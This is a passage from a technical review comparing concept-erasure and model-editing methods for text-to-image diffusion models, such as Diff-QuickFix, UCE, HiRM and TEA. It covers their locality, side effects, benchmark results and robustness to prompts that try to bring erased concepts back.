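TIME's results show that an average score can hide damage to close neighbours of an edited concept. Across 104 single edits, Orgad and colleagues found that the share of neighbouring prompts that still gave the right result fell from 90.1% to 68.3%, while the average CLIP-Score on ordinary captions (multiplied by 100) barely moved, from 31.24 to 30.88. When they applied 82 edits at once, with a much larger $\lambda$, the share of neighbouring prompts that still worked was only 47%. TIME changes different matrices,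 so these figures don't transfer directly to Diff-QuickFix. But the two methods use the same formula, so it would be natural to test Diff-QuickFix on close neighbours after many edits.

### Editing the other layers

To test whether the location matters, Basu and colleagues applied the same edit to each self-attention layer of the text encoder in turn. They measured the CLIP-Score against the original concept, averaged over styles, objects and facts. Only the edit to layer 0, which causal tracing had identified, lowered the score. Edits to layers 1 to 11 left it high, and the example images looked much like those from the unedited model. They conclude that finding the causal state is particularly important for a targeted edit.

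This result is useful for choosing which layer to edit (layer 0), but it is weaker evidence of where the encoder stores knowledge. Being first probably helps an edit, just as it helps a restoration. By block 5, earlier attention layers have had several chances to copy information about Van Gogh to later positions, including the padding, and the UNet reads those positions too. Changing what one layer adds at the end of the name may therefore come too late.

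Research on language models gives more reason for caution. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, the study traced which MLP layers could restore the right answer, then tried to overwrite the fact at various layers with ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues based on their own tracing results. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong trace at a given layer should be easier to overwrite there.

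The tracing effect was a poor predictor of edit success. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. This is partly because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain.

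Hase and colleagues also tried erasing a fact instead of replacing it, which might seem closer to what tracing measures, along with three other variants and three other editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, while editing shows where an intervention can change the outcome, and that a change at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

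In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, by contrast, the edit worked only at the traced layer. This doesn't contradict the GPT-J result, because the two tests have different designs. Hase and colleagues had hundreds of facts whose traces peaked at different layers, so they could test whether the best layer to edit changed with the trace. In the text encoder, every concept traces to layer 0, so the agreement between tracing and editing is a single match. Anything else special about layer 0, such as being first, would explain it equally well.

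The editing methods differ too. ROME searches for a change that makes the model give the new answer. Diff-QuickFix copies the output that the same layer gives for another phrase, without checking what the rest of the model does with it. Its failure at layers 1 to 11 therefore shows only that this edit doesn't work there. A better one might.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used classifiers to pick the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the language model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random heads often did just as well, so the fixed-vector result was weaker evidence than it seemed that truthfulness resides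 in the chosen heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited singly, five were each as effective as training across the whole model.

The trained edits were rank-one changes to the output matrices of attention layers, the same form as a Diff-QuickFix edit with one pair. The Alpaca results don't show whether a trained edit to layer 5 of CLIP's text encoder would remove Van Gogh. Testing this would show whether the knowledge is in layer 0 or whether layer 0 is only where the simple formula works.

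### Where the edit fails

Basu and colleagues tested whether other prompts could bring back Van Gogh's style after the edit removed it. The edit still worked on the misspelling "van gog" and on descriptions such as "Dutch artist with one ear", but "Starry night painting" still produced his style. They point out that this prompt shares no tokens with "Van Gogh". That fits the formula, since a phrase made of different tokens may have little overlap with $k$. It can't be the full explanation, because "Dutch artist with one ear" shares no tokens with the name either. Perhaps the unedited model associates that description only weakly with Van Gogh, so there was little style to remove.

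They expect multiple edits to deal with such cases, presumably by adding "Starry Night" as another phrase to erase. For a famous painter, the list could get long, and each addition risks disturbing more of the model.

Associations with a place are harder to list. After an edit that mapped "Eiffel Tower" to "Taj Mahal", prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. These prompts don't need to name the tower because the UNet has learned to associate it with Paris.

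The edit can also be reversed because the UNet's knowledge remains intact. Basu and colleagues warn that someone with access to the weights could restore Van Gogh's style by fine-tuning the text encoder on his paintings. For a public model such as Stable Diffusion v1.4, it is easier to copy the original output matrix from the published weights.

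## Comparison with other concept-erasure methods

Several other methods for erasing or editing concepts appeared in 2023 and 2024, most of which change the UNet instead of the text encoder. The table lists the main ones and HiRM, a 2026 method that builds on Diff-QuickFix.

| Method | What it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | UNet | Training that steers away from the concept |
| Concept Ablation | UNet | Training towards a replacement concept |
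| TIME | Key and value matrices of the UNet's cross-attention | Closed form |
| UCE | The same matrices | Closed form, with a list of concepts to protect |
| LocoEdit | The same matrices, but only in selected layers | Closed form |
| ReFACT | An MLP layer in the text encoder | Closed form |
| Diff-QuickFix | Output matrix of the text encoder's first self-attention layer | Closed form |
| HiRM | First block of the text encoder | Training against a target set at the last block |

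ESD is the method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It trains the UNet to imitate a modified version of its own original predictions. For a prompt $c$ that names the concept, the target is the guidance formula with a negative scale:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big).$$

The trained UNet then steers images away from Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him, and the user doesn't have to choose a replacement concept. Concept Ablation, from Kumari and colleagues, requires a replacement and trains the UNet to make the same predictions for the original concept as for the replacement.

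TIME, UCE (from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*) and LocoEdit apply much the same least-squares approach as Diff-QuickFix to matrices inside the UNet. LocoEdit uses LocoGen to select which layers to edit.

Like Diff-QuickFix, ReFACT edits the text encoder, but it edits an MLP layer. In the tracing experiments, restoring an MLP never brought a concept back. Editing one can still work, which is another sign that tracing doesn't find every place worth editing.

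### Speed

In 2023, Basu and colleagues compared Diff-QuickFix with ESD and Concept Ablation. All three had similar CLIP-Scores against the erased concepts. An edit took about 1 second with Diff-QuickFix and about 6 to 6.5 minutes with the other two, a speedup of about 360 to 390 times. Basu and colleagues claim a speedup of 1,000 times, which would require an edit to take under 0.4 seconds.

Either factor is a large saving for someone processing hundreds of requests. But the comparison scored only the erased concepts, so it doesn't show which method does the least damage to everything else.

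Diff-QuickFix is faster than methods that require training, but so are other closed-form methods such as UCE, so speed is no reason to prefer it to UCE. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports how long several methods took to remove 100 celebrities. UCE took 2.1 seconds, ESD half an hour and Concept Ablation an hour and a half.

### Styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas

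The most detailed outside test of Diff-QuickFix is in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, ICLR 2026), which introduced HiRM. For styles and objects, the paper uses UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 60 painting styles with 20 kinds of object. The tester starts with a copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 fine-tuned on the benchmark's images, erases one concept, and generates images from prompts such as "A Frogs image in Van Gogh style". A classifier then labels the style and object in each image.

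In the table below, "Erased" is the percentage of images for the target concept that the classifier no longer recognises as that concept. "Kept" is in-domain retention, the percentage of images for other styles (or other objects) that the classifier still labels correctly.

| Method | Styles: erased | Styles: kept | Objects: erased | Objects: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-QuickFix | 96.40 | 93.91 | 94.00 | 98.37 |
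| UCE | 98.40 | 60.22 | 94.31 | 39.35 |
| ESD | 98.58 | 80.97 | 92.15 | 55.78 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.82 | 96.01 | 46.67 | 90.11 |
| HiRM, random target | 95.50 | 89.31 | 93.20 | 98.18 |
| HiRM, semantic target | 96.20 | 92.67 | 96.20 | 97.77 |

Diff-QuickFix compares very well with other methods. UCE and ESD erase styles slightly more often but damage far more of the other concepts, while Concept Ablation preserves other concepts but often fails to erase the target. Even HiRM, which came more than two years later, beats Diff-QuickFix only at erasing objects, and only in its semantic version. However, Lee and colleagues find small visual inconsistencies in Diff-QuickFix's images of other concepts that the classifier's labels don't reflect.

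Diff-QuickFix's lead over UCE is probably overstated. Lee and colleagues ran Diff-QuickFix themselves but took the figures for UCE, ESD and Concept Ablation from the benchmark's published results. UCE's 39.35% is far below other measurements. When Sun and colleagues erased five everyday objects one at a time from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a classifier still recognised 98.51% of UCE's images of other objects. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues erased ten objects with UCE, and accuracy on the others fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points. UCE's result depends on which concepts the user protects, so the benchmark's settings may explain much of the gap. The evidence for Concept Ablation's weakness on objects looks stronger. In Sun and colleagues' test, 97.72% of its target images were still recognisable, almost the same as with no edit.

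The styles are also fairly easy to tell apart. Of the 51 that Lee and colleagues tested, only Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh are named after individual painters, while the rest have names such as "Bricks", "Winter" and "Neon Lines". A high retention score therefore mostly means that erasing "Bricks" doesn't damage "Winter", and an edit that damaged Monet whenever it removed Van Gogh would barely lower the average. Every prompt also names its concept in the same few words, so the benchmark doesn't test indirect descriptions like "Starry night painting", on which Diff-QuickFix failed.

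### Nudity

Diff-QuickFix does worse at erasing nudity. Lee and colleagues tested erasure on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and used a detector to flag nudity. To measure side effects, they generated images for 10,000 COCO captions of ordinary photographs and computed the CLIP-Score. They repeated the test on FLUX.1-dev with 1,000 captions.

| Method | v1.4: flagged (%) | v1.4: CLIP-Score | FLUX: flagged (%) | FLUX: CLIP-Score |
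|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 17.80 | 0.315 | 4.49 | 0.308 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 2.02 | 0.289 | 4.44 | 0.306 |
| UCE | 0.89 | 0.306 | 3.27 | 0.309 |
| ESD | 3.78 | 0.313 | 2.93 | 0.307 |
| Concept Ablation | 1.06 | 0.316 | 1.83 | 0.302 |
| HiRM, random target | 0.96 | 0.304 | 3.23 | 0.308 |
| HiRM, semantic target | 0.66 | 0.306 | not tested | not tested |

On v1.4, Diff-QuickFix removes most of the nudity but lowers the score on ordinary captions by 0.026, about half the drop that Basu and colleagues recorded against outdated facts, where the content was supposed to change. UCE and Concept Ablation both remove more nudity with a smaller drop in the caption score. Diff-QuickFix does better than either on FID, which compares whole sets of images (6.96, against 9.77 and 9.03; lower is better). Its pictures therefore look normal as a group but follow their captions less closely.

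Lee and colleagues attribute this to the kind of concept being erased. A painter's style has a name, whereas nudity often emerges from a combination of cues such as posture and how much skin is visible. They draw on earlier work by Toker and colleagues to describe the encoder's early layers as holding a "bag of concepts", loose features that many prompts share. The later layers combine these features into a coherent meaning. Because that meaning hasn't formed at the first layer, an edit there has to change the shared features, which worsens the results for other prompts.

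The edit formula suggests a simpler contributing cause. Many I2P prompts don't mention nudity explicitly, so the edit can affect them only through their overlap with the erased phrases, and ordinary captions can overlap with those phrases too. The erased terms also included everyday words with innocent uses, such as "bare" and "exposed". One could separate the two explanations by erasing an abstract concept with a single distinctive name and checking whether results on ordinary captions still get worse.

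### How HiRM separates the edit from its target

HiRM trains the weights of the first block, where tracing found the causal state, but measures success at the last block, where the meaning of the prompt has come together. For a prompt that names the concept, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\| h_t^{(L)} - c\, r_t \big\|^2,$$

where $h_t^{(L)}$ is the vector at position $t$ in the last block, $r_t$ is a target vector and the number $c$ sets the target's strength. The blocks in between stay frozen. Training passes the error back through them to the first block, so the first block learns whatever change will produce the desired result at the end. Diff-QuickFix gets no such feedback.

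In the random version, $r_t$ points in a random direction. In the semantic version, the target comes from a replacement phrase, as in Diff-QuickFix. Nudity has no obvious replacement phrase, so Lee and colleagues took the representation of a prompt about nudity and subtracted the difference between prompts with and without nudity. Their conference slides report that the method takes about 1.6 seconds per concept, so it is almost as fast as Diff-QuickFix despite the training.

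HiRM differs from Diff-QuickFix in three ways at once: it trains, it changes a whole block instead of one matrix, and it sets its target at the end of the encoder. To isolate the last of these, Lee and colleagues always trained the first block and varied only the layer where they set a random target. They used 931 of the I2P prompts, of which the unedited model produced nudity for 24.81%:

| Where the target is set | Flagged (%) | CLIP-Score × 100 on captions |
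|---|---|---|
| MLP, first block | 0.75 | 18.72 |
| Output matrix, second block | 3.65 | 25.76 |
| Output matrix, fourth block | 3.76 | 27.49 |
| Output matrix, last block | 2.47 | 30.14 |

The unedited model scores about 31 on the captions. Training with an early target removes the nudity but badly damages much else, while a late target removes nearly as much nudity and lowers the score by less than one point. This is good evidence that the position of the target matters. But part of the early damage could come from the length of the random targets. HiRM sets this length to 500 by default, which may be far too large for the early layers if the test used it at every layer.

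### Moving an edited encoder to another model

An edited text encoder can, in principle, be used in any model with the same encoder. Lee and colleagues tried this with UNets that others had fine-tuned for more attractive images. In the examples, the encoders edited by Diff-QuickFix and HiRM still removed the target object and left other objects and backgrounds largely unchanged. When Lee and colleagues combined the same fine-tuning with UNets edited by UCE, the target disappeared, but poses and backgrounds often changed too.

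FLUX is a harder case because it encodes the prompt with T5 as well as CLIP, and editing CLIP doesn't change T5's vectors. Diff-QuickFix lowered the share of flagged I2P images from 4.49% to 4.44%, a difference of two or three images if each prompt ran once. It had a larger effect on prompts written to provoke nudity. HiRM, which also edits only CLIP, lowered the I2P share to 3.23%, a 28% reduction. Lee and colleagues' claim that HiRM cut nudity on FLUX by nearly half refers to the prompts written to provoke it.

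Edits to the two parts of a model can also complement each other. On FLUX, adding the HiRM encoder to Concept Ablation lowered the share of flagged images from 1.83% to 1.11% without changing the CLIP-Score. But Lee and colleagues also paired a HiRM encoder that suppressed nudity with a UNet edited by another method, SPEED, to remove 50 celebrities. With this pairing, recognition of the remaining celebrities fell from 88.48% to 79.30%.

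### Closed-form edits in 2026

Newer closed-form methods have focused on preserving the concepts that are not being erased. UCE protects the concepts on its list only approximately, because its formula minimises the total error over erased and protected concepts together. Zhang and colleagues prove that when a protected concept is closely related to the erased one, UCE must change it by at least a fixed fraction of the change to the erased concept.

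Their method, Double Projections, makes protection a strict condition. Let $k_\perp$ be the part of the erased concept's vector $k$ that is at right angles to every protected vector. In the notation used earlier for Diff-QuickFix, the change to the matrix for one concept is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - W'k)\,k_\perp^T}{\|k_\perp\|^2}.$$

This is Diff-QuickFix's update with $k_\perp$ in place of $k$ and no penalty $\lambda$. Any protected vector $p$ has $k_\perp \cdot p = 0$, so its output doesn't change, while the erased concept's output fully changes to that of its replacement.

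In the earlier two-dimensional example, with $k = (2,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$, Diff-QuickFix shifted the partly related vector (1, 1). Protecting that vector gives $k_\perp = (1,-1)$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now (1, 1) stays where it was and (2, 0) moves exactly to (0, 1). But (0, 3), which Diff-QuickFix left unchanged, moves to (3, 1.5), because protecting (1, 1) shifted the disturbance to a vector that wasn't on the list. A real encoder has hundreds of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid this, but the user still has to choose the list well.

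In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a classifier still recognised the erased object in an average of 0.8% of images with their method, compared with 7.8% for UCE. Accuracy on other objects fell by 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. On FLUX, where they edited the embedding layers, the erased object still appeared in 1.0% of images, compared with 23.9% for UCE. Protection is imperfect because the encoder adds information about word positions and combines information from different words, so the vectors in a real prompt differ from those on the list. The same constraint would fit Diff-QuickFix's output matrix and seems an obvious thing to try.

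Sun and colleagues object to editing a matrix by adding $\Delta$ because this changes the lengths of its columns and the angles between them, as well as their directions. In a small experiment on cross-attention, halving every weight barely affected pictures of cats. Rotating all the columns together changed what the model drew for "cat", and rotating each column separately ruined the images. They therefore multiply the matrix by a single rotation-like matrix $P$, with $P^TP = I$, which preserves lengths and angles. The best $P$ also has a closed-form solution.

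Their method, OCE, removed 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds. A face detector still recognised 3.44% of the erased celebrities and correctly identified 94.42% of the others. For UCE the figures were 58.67% and 76.79%, compared with 2.45% and 90.89% when it erased only ten celebrities. This decline matters for Diff-QuickFix because Basu and colleagues' tests of many edits at once measured only how well it removed the concepts, not how well it preserved others. OCE is less suitable for correcting a fact, because the result can fall between the old concept and the replacement.

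### Training the text encoder in 2026

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that crafted prompts or light fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back. In Lee and colleagues' tests with crafted prompts, Diff-QuickFix was less robust than HiRM in every case but more robust than ESD in most.

The strongest recent results on this problem also come from editing the text encoder. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the encoder in about 5 seconds, using pairs of prompts that differ in whether they contain the concept (250 pairs for nudity). A second, small network learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A further loss term keeps the vectors for prompts without the concept close to their original values.

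The reasoning is that the image generator sees only the encoder's output. Farashah and colleagues prove the bound

$$R_{\text{concept}} \le R_{\text{harmless}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d,$$

where each $R$ is the probability that the concept appears in an image from that kind of prompt, and $d$ measures how well a classifier could separate the two kinds of output. If the outputs are inseparable and harmless prompts stay harmless, the concept can't appear. The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the training pairs, so its value for other prompts has to come from experiments.

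On Stable Diffusion v1.4, crafted prompts produced nudity 92.58% of the time without an edit, 43.36% with UCE, 32.62% with ESD and 1.14% with TEA. TEA also lowered the CLIP-Score on ordinary captions (multiplied by 100) from 31.45 to 30.72. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which also uses T5, TEA reduced the nudity rate from 42.79% to 7.49%. The edited encoders also reduced the rate on FLUX without further training.

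TEA is less effective at preserving similar concepts. After it removed Van Gogh, images in other artists' styles changed by 0.18 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.05 for UCE. UCE also changed the Van Gogh images less, by 0.25 compared with 0.40 for TEA. When TEA removed ten celebrities, it kept recognition of them below 1%, but recognition of other celebrities fell from 89.8% to 82.6%. Farashah and colleagues leave robustness to later fine-tuning as an open problem.
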